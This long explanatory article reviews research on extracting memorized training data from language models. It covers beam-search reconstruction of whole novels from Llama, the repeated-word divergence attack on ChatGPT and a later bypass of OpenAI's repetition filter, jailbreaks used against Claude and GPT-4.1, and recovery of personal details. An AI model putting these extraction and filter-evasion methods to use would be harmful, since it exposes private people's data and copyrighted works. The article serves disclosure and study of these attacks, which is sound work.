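Most models had memorized almost nothing of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized, on average, about 0.6 percent of the sequences in Books3, but it had memorized effectively all of *1984*. Popular books tended to have the highest coverage, though popularity doesn't explain the differences between models. At the study's usual threshold of one in a thousand, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1 percent for Llama 3.1 70B but 3.9 percent for DeepSeek's 67B model and 5.8 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the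 same size. Within the Llama family, newer versions usually memorized more than older ones of similar size. Developers' training choices clearly matter a lot, but the study can't show which ones.

Low coverage can also mean that the prefix was too short. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage on Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes. A rights holder who has the whole book can supply 800 tokens, so the 50-token figures understate how much of the book they could extract.

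Two checks support the claim that these matches come from memorization. Microsoft didn't train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it reproduced only widely copied quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible. They also tested Llama on books published after its training ended. For the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life* (2025), no continuation reached a probability of one in a quadrillion, except in the copyright notice and popular quotes.

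Even with high coverage, an attacker trying to steal the book this way would need half the text as prefixes to obtain the other half, might need a thousand attempts for each 50-token piece, and would have no way to tell which of the thousand outputs was correct.

### Writing out a whole novel

For one book, the attacker needed only six tokens of the text. Cooper and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 70B with "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the model generated nearly the entire 304-page book. The program was about 100 lines of ordinary code. It generated 50 tokens at a time, added them to the prompt, and dropped the oldest tokens once the prompt reached 3,000 tokens. From then on, the prompt contained only text the model had generated.

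The result scored 0.992 on a measure of word-for-word similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitalization and italics markers, and the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

This attack depended on control over decoding. The team used beam search with eight partial continuations, which looks for the most probable sequence as a whole. Ordinary sampling would almost certainly have made an error somewhere. If each 50-token step had a 99 percent chance of being exactly right, the chance of getting all 2,000 steps right would be about two in a billion. Greedy decoding avoids the randomness but can't undo a wrong token, whereas beam search can drop a continuation that started well and then became improbable.

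The model also tended to end its output at the end of a chapter, so the team deleted the end-of-text token and inserted the next chapter's heading. Anyone with the weights can do this. On a commercial service, the provider controls how the model selects tokens and when it stops, and *Extracting books from production language models* extracted books from chatbots within those limits.

Cooper and colleagues call the *Harry Potter* result an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the books they tested, but it isn't unique. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 70B to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens. They also found that extraction rates rose with a book's popularity.

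### Counting near-copies

Exact matching misses a continuation that differs from the book by one space. To measure near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues wanted the total probability of all continuations within five token edits of the true text. Adding these up directly is infeasible because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token continuation has more than a trillion variants with just one or two tokens replaced. Random sampling can estimate the total, but it is slow, requiring about 100,000 samples for a passage near the one-in-a-thousand threshold.

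Their alternative is a beam search that considers only tokens the sampling method could select. It extends each of 20 partial continuations with the 40 most likely next tokens, keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800 candidates, and repeats. After the last token, it keeps all 800 instead of cutting them to 20. The researchers discard those more than five edits from the true text and add up the probabilities of the rest. The total is a lower bound on the probability of generating a near-copy, since the search may have dropped others along the way. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 random samples.

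Such a narrow search works because a highly probable continuation consists mostly of the model's first choices. Any token other than the most likely one has a probability of at most one half. Ten such tokens would bring the continuation's probability below one in a thousand, so a continuation above that threshold contains at most nine of them among its 50 tokens.

In the earlier example from *The Great Gatsby*, counting all the near-copies the search found raised the probability from 14.31 percent to at least 71.6 percent. The next table compares the methods on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B.

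| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total probability of at least one in a thousand | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The broadest measure therefore finds about four times as many extractable passages as the standard test. Rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model was trained, so looser matching produced few false alarms.

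The gap grows with model size. For *The Great Gatsby*, allowing near-copies added 76 extractable windows on Llama 2 7B and 1,606 on Llama 2 70B, bringing the larger model's total to 4,324. Of the 1,606, 1,289 had no chance of an exact match. Many of the differences were as small as a space after a dash, and the researchers suggest that the model may have learned from several editions of the book. A publisher would care little about such differences, so the exact-match figures are too low for copyright purposes. Exact matching is the better measure for phone numbers, because a single wrong digit makes the output useless.

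### Comparing with text the model never saw

All these tests need a threshold above which a probability indicates memorization. The researchers chose a cautious threshold of one in a thousand before they had a way to calculate one. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues derive the threshold from the model's behaviour on similar text that can't have been in the training data.

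They illustrate the need for this by asking a model to repeat a passage. The chat version of OLMo 2 32B did so word for word for 70.1 percent of 3,000 training passages and 70.6 percent of 3,000 passages from after its training. Without the second result, the first would look like massive extraction.

For a real attack, the researchers first score a set of unseen passages of the same kind. If they use 5,000 passages and accept a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, the threshold is the fifth-highest score, and they count a training passage as memorized only if it scores higher. Another unseen passage of the same kind would be equally likely to land at any rank among the 5,001, so it would score above the threshold only about once in a thousand times.

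For 10-token Wikipedia continuations, this method gave a threshold of 95 percent, because OLMo 2 can guess many short phrases it has never seen. For 50-token continuations, the threshold was about nine in a million. With a false-positive rate of about 0.1 percent and the expected false positives subtracted, 2.64 percent of the long continuations counted as memorized, compared with 1.06 percent of the short ones. The model reproduces short strings far more often, so a test on them would have given the opposite impression.

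Books need a different comparison because each is a single work, with no population to sample from. The team paired *The Da Vinci Code* with Dan Brown's 2025 novel, which can't have been in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, and did the same for books by three other authors. They used the highest score in the unseen book as the threshold for the older one. They first had to remove quotations of older works from the unseen books. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model has memorized.

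The four thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and almost none of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*.

These shares depend heavily on how well the books in each pair match. A single predictable sentence in the newer book can raise the threshold, and a less predictable newer book can lower it too far. When the team raised each threshold by a factor of 100,000, *The Da Vinci Code* still had 55.6 percent coverage, so most of the result doesn't depend on passages near the threshold.

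An attacker could extract very little of this memorized text. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95 percent chance of success, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. With 100,000 attempts per passage, which the researchers treat as realistic, an attacker could extract 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly and 18.7 percent with up to five edits. The researchers therefore propose calling text "extractably memorized" only if it scores above the matched threshold and is likely to be extracted within a stated budget.

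Control over decoding also changes how much computation an attack needs. The beam search for near-copies takes about as much computation as 20 samples, and the 800 continuations it returns for each prefix included exact matches covering 10.4 percent of the novel. Some of these would not have turned up even in 100,000 random samples. But an attacker who doesn't have the book can't tell which of the 800 continuations is right. Taking only the most probable one for each prefix recovers 6.1 percent of the novel exactly, or 13.6 percent if small differences are allowed.

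*First Principles* applies the same standard to earlier work, some of which had overstated extraction. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models, counted every run of five or more matching words, and its prompts contained detailed plot summaries that could have supplied some of those words. *Rethinking LLM Memorization Through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) searched for artificial prompts that produce a given sentence, and treated the sentence as memorized if the prompt was shorter than the sentence. With a slightly relaxed version of that method, Cooper and colleagues got Llama 2 13B to produce both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained.

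Cooper and colleagues think other studies made the opposite mistake. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) argued that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, because models also complete passages that their training data doesn't contain word for word. Cooper's group replies that the experiments left near-duplicates of those passages in the training data, so the models could have memorized the duplicates. The objection is strong for famous texts such as the US Constitution, which exist in many slightly different copies.

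### Varying the prompt and the model

The experiments so far gave the attacker one model and one prefix per passage. More and colleagues point out that developers often release several sizes and versions of a model trained on largely the same data, and that an attacker can change the prompt. They counted each of 100,000 passages from the Pile as extracted if any combination of prompt, model size and training stage reproduced the next 50 tokens. They used Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and several copies saved late in training, after the models had been trained on the passages.

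Longer prefixes worked better on average, but some passages could be extracted only with a shorter one. Smaller models also reproduced some passages that the largest model didn't. Varying the prompt alone extracted over 20 percent more than the best single prompt, and using several training stages extracted about 1.5 times as much as using one. Combining any two kinds of variation extracted two to three times as much as the basic setup of one model and a 50-token prefix.

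These variations require no extra knowledge of the text. An attacker who has 500 tokens of the opening can delete the first 400 or put random characters in front. The variations do require extra computing, and More and colleagues compared ways of using a fixed amount of it. Running several attacks on smaller models often extracted more data than running a single attack on the largest. But their best strategy searched every combination of attacks for the one that extracted the most, and a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which combination that was.

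The same method seemed to work on personal data. More and colleagues took 2,000 names, addresses and similar details from the Pile, gave the models the text before each one, and checked whether the detail appeared in the next 100 tokens. The best single setup recovered 22.16 percent of them. Combining results from several model sizes recovered 30.97 percent, and combining results from several training stages recovered 33.07 percent.

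The personal-data figures are weaker evidence of memorization than the 50-token matches by the standard of *First Principles*. A person's name may already appear earlier in the prompt, and a model can sometimes guess an email address from a name and a company. Testing more models with more attempts also produces more lucky guesses. A comparison with similar details from pages the models were not trained on would show how many of the 33 percent are guesses.

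### Who has the opening of a passage?

More and colleagues describe their attacker as an auditor who already has the text and wants to know whether the model has stored it. This could be a developer with access to the training set or an outside researcher studying a model with public data. Both can easily get true prefixes, and their results show how much a model has stored before an adversary tries to extract it.

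A rights holder also has the whole text, so extracting the book gives them nothing new to read, but the result can serve as evidence in a copyright suit. Someone who wants to read the book for free can easily find the opening lines of most published books, but those lines are enough only when the model has memorized nearly everything that follows, as with *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues think people are unlikely to pirate books this way because there are easier methods.

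Private data is harder for an outsider to extract, because the text around it is usually private or obscure too. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested how exact the opening has to be. They prompted models with the 200 tokens that preceded email addresses, phone numbers or Twitter handles in English web pages from the Pile. Some of the attacks still worked after they translated the prompts into Italian, Spanish, French or German. When they paraphrased the prompts, the success rate dropped sharply, even in English. A faithful translation keeps the names and the order of the details, which someone who only roughly remembers the page will get wrong.

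An outsider has the best chance if they know the fixed format of a record. If a form always lists name, employer and phone number in the same order with the same labels, an attacker who knows the victim's name and employer can write the exact text that comes before the number. The name is needed to single out the victim, because the labels are the same in every record. The attacker doesn't need to know the number in advance, since calling it shows whether it is right. Hayes and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries a user can make, so that such an attacker runs out of attempts before extracting the number. That works only while the model can be reached only through an interface, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can make as many attempts as their hardware allows.

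## Making a chatbot leak without knowing its data: ChatGPT in 2023

In 2023, nobody outside OpenAI could download ChatGPT's weights or read its training data. Users could send messages and read the replies, but the interface didn't return token probabilities. Nasr and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, under these limits. They knew none of its training text in advance, tried to extract any training passage they could, and spent about $200 on queries.

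### Two obstacles to extraction

GPT-3.5-turbo is an aligned model, meaning that OpenAI took a model that continues text and trained it further to answer as an assistant and refuse some requests.

Attacks on base models, which haven't been trained to chat, rely on the model reading the attacker's prompt last, so that it continues the prompt. A chat service puts the user's message inside a template, with the operator's instructions before it and a marker after it that starts the assistant's turn. Users can't remove the marker, so if someone sends half a sentence, the model replies to it instead of continuing it.

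A user can still explicitly ask the model to continue a passage, but the further training often leads it to deflect. ChatGPT had memorized a passage about the BBC, but when Nasr and colleagues gave it the text up to "The total number of staff is" and asked it to write the passage out and continue, it began by apologizing and objected that the user hadn't given complete information about the staff.

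### Why the model looked safe

The team first tried a chatbot version of the attack that had worked on open models. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to write out five random tokens from Wikipedia and then continue. In one case it copied the tokens and added, "Hello! How can I assist you today?" Only 0.02 percent of the 50 million generated tokens were part of a 50-token match with the nine terabytes of web text used in place of the training data. That is about 10,000 tokens, or at most 200 separate passages.

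Even OPT 1.3B, the model that leaked least in the earlier tests, had a rate of 0.031 percent. The rate for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a similar OpenAI model that follows instructions but doesn't hold conversations, was 0.85 percent, about 40 times that of the chat model.

On these figures, GPT-3.5-turbo seemed to have memorized less than any other model the team tested. Larger models usually memorize more, so such a low figure would have suggested that GPT-3.5-turbo was very small, which was hard to believe given how well it performed. The other possibility was that it had memorized a lot, but its chat training kept it from reproducing the text.

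### Repeating one word

To get past the chat training, the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It did so several hundred times, then produced unrelated text that read like web pages rather than an assistant's reply. They called this divergence. Much of the text was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from the training data. The researchers ran such prompts many times and searched the text after the repetitions.

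The attack worked only with single-token words, and among these, "company" produced training data 164 times as often as "know". In the instruct model, which returned token probabilities, the probability of another repetition fell from 90 percent to below 0.1 percent after about 250 repetitions of a one-token word. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 percent even after several thousand repetitions.

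Nasr and colleagues suspected that the repetition imitates the start of a new document. Developers train models on documents joined with a marker between them, and the models learn to ignore everything before the marker. OpenAI doesn't let users insert this marker, but a long run of one token might have a similar effect and make the model disregard the instruction to act as an assistant.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found a mechanism in Llama 2 that fits this guess. A model represents each token partly by a weighted average of that token and the ones before it. The first token's average contains only itself, and the first layer uses this to identify it. Later layers then give the first token an unusually large weight, which helps the model write fluently. If five words of instruction precede 500 copies of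 "poem", and all get roughly equal weight, the instruction makes up only 1 percent of the average at the last copy. That average is almost the same as for a "poem" standing alone, so the first layer can hardly distinguish the two, and the model treats the last copy as another first token.

The repetitions needed for this ranged from about 450 for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 1 to about 4,000 for a small Llama 3 model. The mechanism explains why a model loses track of its instruction, but Yona and colleagues say it remains unclear how this leads the model to output training data.

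### What the attack recovered

The $200 attack extracted more than 10,000 distinct verbatim passages. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same cost. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, ran to over 4,000 characters, and several hundred others were longer than 1,000. About 3 percent of the output was training text, 150 times the rate of the earlier attempt.

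The passages included paragraphs from novels, all of "The Raven", the abstract of a paper in *Nature*, and a bitcoin address. The address is especially good evidence of memorization because nobody could guess such a random string.

The team also checked 15,000 outputs and found memorized personal information in 16.9 percent of them. Because they counted names, birthdays and web addresses as well as phone numbers and home addresses, this percentage doesn't measure how many private people were exposed. The paper puts the number of individuals at "dozens". The 2025 version searched only for phone numbers and email addresses, and found them in 9.5 percent of 15,309 outputs.

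Nasr and colleagues also used the extracted passages to test how well the chat training had hidden them. They prompted GPT-3.5-turbo with each of the 1,000 longest passages, leaving out the last 50 tokens. The model completed only 3.5 percent exactly, although it had written all of them during the attack. The instruct model completed 75 percent. A known-prefix test is usually a fairly good guide to what an attacker can extract, but here it would have led even an auditor with true training passages to conclude that the chat model was safe. The team therefore recommends testing the base model as well as the finished product.

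### Recognising text that isn't on the web

As with the other models whose training data is secret, the matches give only a lower bound. To estimate how much the size of the nine-terabyte collection mattered, the researchers searched random parts of it. With 200 gigabytes, they would have found slightly under 20 percent of the matches. They predicted that doubling the full collection would yield about 20 percent more matches, if the added text were of the same kind.

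Every passage that the team confirmed was already public, so the experiment can't show how much non-public text the attack extracted. Companies such as OpenAI also train on licensed or proprietary data. If ChatGPT had written out a page of an unpublished contract, the team could not have told it apart from invented text by searching.

A real attacker would need some other way to tell private training text from text the model made up. Nasr and colleagues tried the best ranking from the GPT-2 attack, which compares a passage's perplexity with its compressed size. They report high precision, but at best a little over 30 percent of the selected passages turned up in a manual web search. About 30 percent of all 494 sampled passages were on the web, so the ranking seems to have added little. It also requires token probabilities, which GPT-3.5-turbo's interface didn't provide.

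Looking for agreement between samples, which helped to identify memorized DNA in Evo 2, would not have helped much either, because ChatGPT produced 93 percent of the memorized strings only once. An attacker who spent more might see more repeats, but would still have to distinguish memorized strings from stock phrases.

Contact details are easier to check, because the attacker can call a phone number or write to an email address. The attacker has no similar test for a paragraph from a private letter without already knowing something about its contents. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8 percent contained some that the team found in the web text. An attacker who believed whatever looked like personal information would therefore often have been right, though a short string such as a common name can match by accident.

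### What OpenAI blocked

Milad Nasr noticed ChatGPT's odd response to repeated words on July 11, 2023, while working on something else. By July 31, he and his colleagues had found that some of the output matched a public training set. They reported the problem to OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, after the customary 90-day disclosure period. The attack had not worked on any other commercial model they had tried by then, and it has long since stopped working on ChatGPT.

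Around the time of publication, OpenAI began to reject prompts that repeated a single token many times. The team's blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, describes this kind of measure as patching an exploit without fixing the vulnerability. Filtering prompts blocks the repeated-word attack, but the model has still memorized its training data and can still be pushed out of its assistant behaviour, because the filter doesn't change its weights.

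In *Bye Bye Bye*, Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two security engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox, soon showed that the filter let through prompts filled with thousands of copies of a two-token phrase. GPT-3.5 responded to such prompts with text from the manual of a programming tool, and GPT-4 with a near-copy of a passage from Genesis. Nasr and colleagues had found that multi-token words never worked, but they had mostly relied on the model to produce the repetitions. Breitenbach and Wood's attack worked when they put the copies in the prompt themselves, whereas when they asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, it kept repeating for more than 10,700 tokens.

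This is weaker evidence of extraction than the original attack produced, because no sentence from the manual matched on more than 43 tokens, below the usual threshold of 50, and both texts are public and widely copied. Dropbox reported the findings on January 24, 2024, and OpenAI still confirmed them as extraction vulnerabilities. Five days after the report, the filter also blocked repeated phrases.

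A filter for repetition can also miss prompts that don't repeat anything. Yona and colleagues caused the same internal failure in Llama 2 with different tokens that its first layer handles alike. They then modified the model to hold one neuron at its normal value for every token after the first. This stopped the divergence in their examples and changed scores on standard tests by less than two percentage points, but it didn't remove any memorized text. They didn't measure how much training data their own attack could extract.

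### Repetition attacks on other models

Other models also diverge, but they rarely produce training data when they do. All 12 open models that Nasr and colleagues tested diverged. Pythia 1.4B did so 85 percent of the time but produced memorized text in fewer than 0.05 percent of cases. Ordinary web prompts extract plenty of memorized text from the same model. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44 percent of 3,750 attempts, which cost $113 and yielded text from 23 training documents.

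Google has since run this test on its own models, whose output it can compare with the real training data. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a divergence rate of roughly 59 percent for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google also found much less memorization in the Gemini 2 generation than in earlier models, and no personal information in the memorized outputs, so the divergence rate is a poor measure of how much a model leaks.

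A model that withstands the repetition attack may still be vulnerable to others. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) tried 500 repetition prompts on each of three aligned Llama models and extracted nothing. They had noticed that before a repetition prompt made a base model produce training text, the model became extremely uncertain about the next token, so they used the weights to search for strings of tokens that cause such uncertainty. After they also fine-tuned the aligned models on questions paired with wrong answers, between 2.8 and 6 percent of the prompts they found produced a verbatim passage.

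This attacker needs the model's weights but no training text. Ko and colleagues didn't test the method on ChatGPT. However, ChatGPT's users could pay to fine-tune its model through OpenAI's service, which Nasr's group later used to extract more training data.

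## Asking commercial chatbots to continue a book

The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT could not target a particular book, because the attacker had no control over which passages the model produced. An attacker who knows how a book begins can instead ask a model to continue from there. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried this between mid-August and mid-September 2025 on four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3.

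The assumed attacker knows the first sentence or two of a book and sees only the text of the replies. The attacker can change a few settings, such as the temperature, and is willing to send hundreds of requests.

### A probe and then many requests

The researchers first gave the model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. They compared the reply with the short passage that comes next in the book, and went on only if the longest unbroken match covered at least 60 percent of that passage. This threshold is low, but they used it only to decide whether a longer attempt was worth paying for.

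Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a plain request to continue a book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used a jailbreak that automatically resubmits altered versions of a request until the model complies.

In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue. They supplied no more of the book, so the model had only the opening and its own earlier replies to work from. A run ended when the model refused or wrote a closing phrase such as "THE END", or when the researchers reached a set number of requests. Server errors ended some runs early. The researchers then joined the replies together and compared the result with the book.

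The known-prefix test works poorly on commercial chatbots because, like GPT-3.5-turbo, they tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it. The attacker therefore has to ask for a continuation, and request a whole book in pieces. The team that extracted *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B also worked in pieces, but relied on beam search, which commercial interfaces don't offer.

### Measuring how much of a book came out

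The chatbots' output departed from the books more often than Llama's had. The researchers therefore needed a measure that would tolerate small differences without counting accidental matches. They called it near-verbatim recall, or nv-recall:

nv-recall = (words reproduced in long, near-verbatim blocks) / (words in the whole book)

To find the blocks, a program first standardizes capitalization, quotation marks and dashes. It then finds the longest run of words that the output shares with the book, and repeats the search in the text before and after that run. This produces a list of exact matches that appear in the same order in both texts.

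The program then merges and filters these matches twice. In the first round, it merges neighbouring blocks with gaps of up to two words between them and drops any block shorter than 20 words. In the second round, it merges blocks with gaps of up to ten words and drops any block shorter than 100 words. The length of a gap in the output can differ from its length in the book by at most one word in the first round and three in the second. Words inside a gap don't count towards a block's length.

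Suppose a model's output shares three blocks with a 10,000-word book. The first two, of 60 and 70 words, are five words apart in both texts, and the third, of 90 words, is far from either. The five-word gap is too wide for the first round to merge, but the round keeps all three blocks because each is longer than 20 words. The second round merges the first two into a 130-word block, which is long enough to keep, and drops the 90-word block because it is too short. The nv-recall is 130 / 10,000, or 1.3 percent.

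The lone block would have passed the usual 50-token test, since 90 words are about 120 tokens. Ahmed and colleagues accepted such losses to be sure of everything they did count. The first round removes short accidental matches before the looser second round can merge them. Real extraction can survive both rounds even when punctuation breaks it up. In one stretch of *Frankenstein*, Claude's output matched the book in six separate pieces, which the program merged into a single block of 141 matching words.

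The measure also misses text that a model reproduces out of order, and it counts each passage once, however often the model repeats it.

### Results for thirteen books

The researchers tried thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States. They chose most of them because Llama 3.1 70B had memorized them heavily, so the results can't show what would happen with a typical book. The next table gives each model's best run on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the second phase, and the number of jailbreak attempts is how many it took to get the best first-phase result.

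| Model | nv-recall | Longest block | Jailbreak attempts | Requests to continue | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | none needed | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | none needed | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | 31 | $1.37 |

The word counts in the paper's appendix give slightly lower shares for this book: 92.3, 74.0, 69.0 and 3.9 percent. The smallest share, from GPT-4.1, is still about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue.

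Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, though the copies were not clean. Its version of *The Great Gatsby*, for example, repeated long passages it had already written. But 33 of the 41 runs on books other than the first *Harry Potter* had an nv-recall of 10 percent or less.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
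| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | 9.4% | 14.8% | not run |
| *1984* | 95.5% | 5.9% | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.1% |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | failed the probe |

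No model reproduced much more than 10 percent of *The Catcher in the Rye*, *Catch-22* or *A Game of Thrones*. The first probe failed on all four models for the thirteenth book, Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*.

A low percentage can still be a lot of text when the book is long. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is about 3,700 words.

The procedure can also miss text that the model has memorized. Most runs reproduced at least part of the first chapter and then drifted away from the book. After that, each new request has the model continue text that isn't in the book, and it may never return to the original. The procedure started from the beginning of each book and in most cases ran only once, so a model could have memorized later chapters without ever reaching them.

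### What persistence buys

Ahmed and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1 by restarting at every chapter. They gave the model the first sentence of each chapter, and when it refused to continue, they waited and sent the same request again. GPT-4.1 often refused several times before complying. This recovered more of the books than the single run had, so a refusal at the end of chapter one didn't prove that the model hadn't memorized chapter two.

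The more persistent attack makes a stronger assumption, that the attacker has the opening of every chapter. Anyone who owns the book can easily supply these, but someone trying to get the book for free would find it much harder. The attack also cost more. All the GPT-4.1 runs on *Harry Potter* together cost up to $22.36, compared with at most $1.37 for the main run.

Claude was expensive for a different reason. Each request to continue also sends the model everything written so far, and Anthropic charges for that input. If each reply has r tokens, the nth request carries about n × r tokens, and n requests together carry about

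r × n² / 2

tokens of input. Claude's 480 replies for *Harry Potter* averaged about 245 tokens, which gives an estimate of 28 million input tokens. The actual number was 29 million, for an output of only 118,000. Because the input grows with the square of the number of requests, a book twice as long would need about four times as much.

An attacker might also have to spend more than the cost of the best run. The $2.44 for Gemini doesn't include the search for settings that worked well. The researchers' runs on *Harry Potter* during that search cost $171.26 in total. Someone who already knew the settings could avoid this expense, but only until Google changed the service.

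An attacker can't tell in advance which books will be worth the cost of a run. Grok 3's run on *The Hunger Games* cost $167.76 and recovered 2.3 percent of the novel. Claude's run on *Beloved* cost $189.20 and produced about 102,000 words, slightly more than the novel contains, but only 1,957 of them were in blocks long enough to count as extracted.

The researchers found that the text that didn't match a book often used its characters, plot and themes, so someone without a copy of *Beloved* might not notice that the output wasn't the novel's actual text. GPT-4.1 wrote a scene in which Ser Waymar, a young lord from *A Game of Thrones*, fights the icy creatures called the Others. The scene follows the plot of the novel, but the wording is the model's own. Even in Gemini's successful run on *Harry Potter*, about 15,000 of the 76,000 words it wrote were outside the matching blocks. Some of those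 words were probably genuine text that the measure had missed, but a reader without the book couldn't tell which.

As with open-weight models, the attack is therefore a poor way to pirate a novel and more useful to a rights holder who wants evidence for a lawsuit. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that any study of an attack on a commercial system should report its cost, which largely determines whether the attack is practical. He also distinguishes between a book that comes out in order after one short prompt and fragments that nobody could assemble without the original. Only a fairly complete copy could take a sale away from the author.

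The effort needed to extract a work may also matter in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect judges to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract.

### Why the percentages don't rank the models

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the *Harry Potter* results to rank Claude as the leakiest model and GPT-4.1 as the safest, because they ran the procedure differently on each model.

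The researchers chose the combination of Gemini settings that extracted the most from *Harry Potter*, then used it for every other book. The 76.8 percent they extracted from *Harry Potter* is therefore close to the best they could get, but other combinations worked better for some of the other books. This tuning may partly explain why Gemini's result for *Harry Potter* is so far above its results for the rest.

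The number of requests also varied. The researchers sent Claude up to 600 for most books but allowed 1,000 for *The Hobbit* because Claude was still producing matching text. After all 600 requests for *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, Claude had written only 97,000 words, about half the length of the novel, so it could not have scored much above 49 percent even if every word had been right.

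The jailbreak also complicates the comparison, because the researchers used it only on Claude and GPT-4.1, and it might have changed the results for Gemini and Grok. The number of attempts it needed is a rough measure of how well a model resisted, but this number varied greatly from book to book. GPT-4.1 usually took far more attempts than Claude, and 20 times as many for the first *Harry Potter*, but the two were almost equal for *The Hobbit*, at 24 and 23.

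In an early test, the researchers extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website, but couldn't do so reliably through OpenAI's developer interface. The main experiments all used developer interfaces, so their results may understate what an ordinary user could extract through a chat window.

The experiments show that each of the four models had memorized long passages of at least one copyrighted book, and that a patient user could extract them. A fair ranking of the models would need many more books and the same conditions for every model.

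### Inferring what was in the training data

None of the four companies has published its training data, so the researchers had to infer from the output that a passage had been in it.

The argument rests on the length and accuracy of the matches. A 100-word passage is about 135 tokens. Even if a model that had never seen the passage had a 90 percent chance of getting each token right, it would reproduce the whole passage less than once in a million attempts. Many of the blocks were far longer than 100 words, and the longest was 9,070 words. The model also couldn't have copied the matches from the prompts, because after the opening they contained nothing from the book except what the model had already written.

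As a check, the researchers ran the first probe on *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. The probe failed on every model, as expected. Because the book never reached the second phase, the test couldn't show how often the merging rules would produce a false match, though the 100-word minimum makes such matches very unlikely.

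The inference that a model trained on a text covers only the passages it reproduced. Ahmed and colleagues claim that a whole book was in the training data only for the four books that Claude reproduced almost completely. The output also can't show where a company got the text. The books were available in Books3 and other pirated collections, but a model could have learned a famous passage from web pages that quote it.

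### After the companies were told

The four services had some protection against this kind of request. Gemini sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to Google's documentation on the recitation of copyrighted material, though the researchers found ways to reduce this. Grok 3 reproduced part of *1984*, but its reply to the 24th request was an offer to continue the story in a way that respected the original. Most runs on Claude, Gemini and Grok still went on for dozens or hundreds of requests without a refusal, so output filters were a weak defence in these tests.

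The researchers reported their findings to the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

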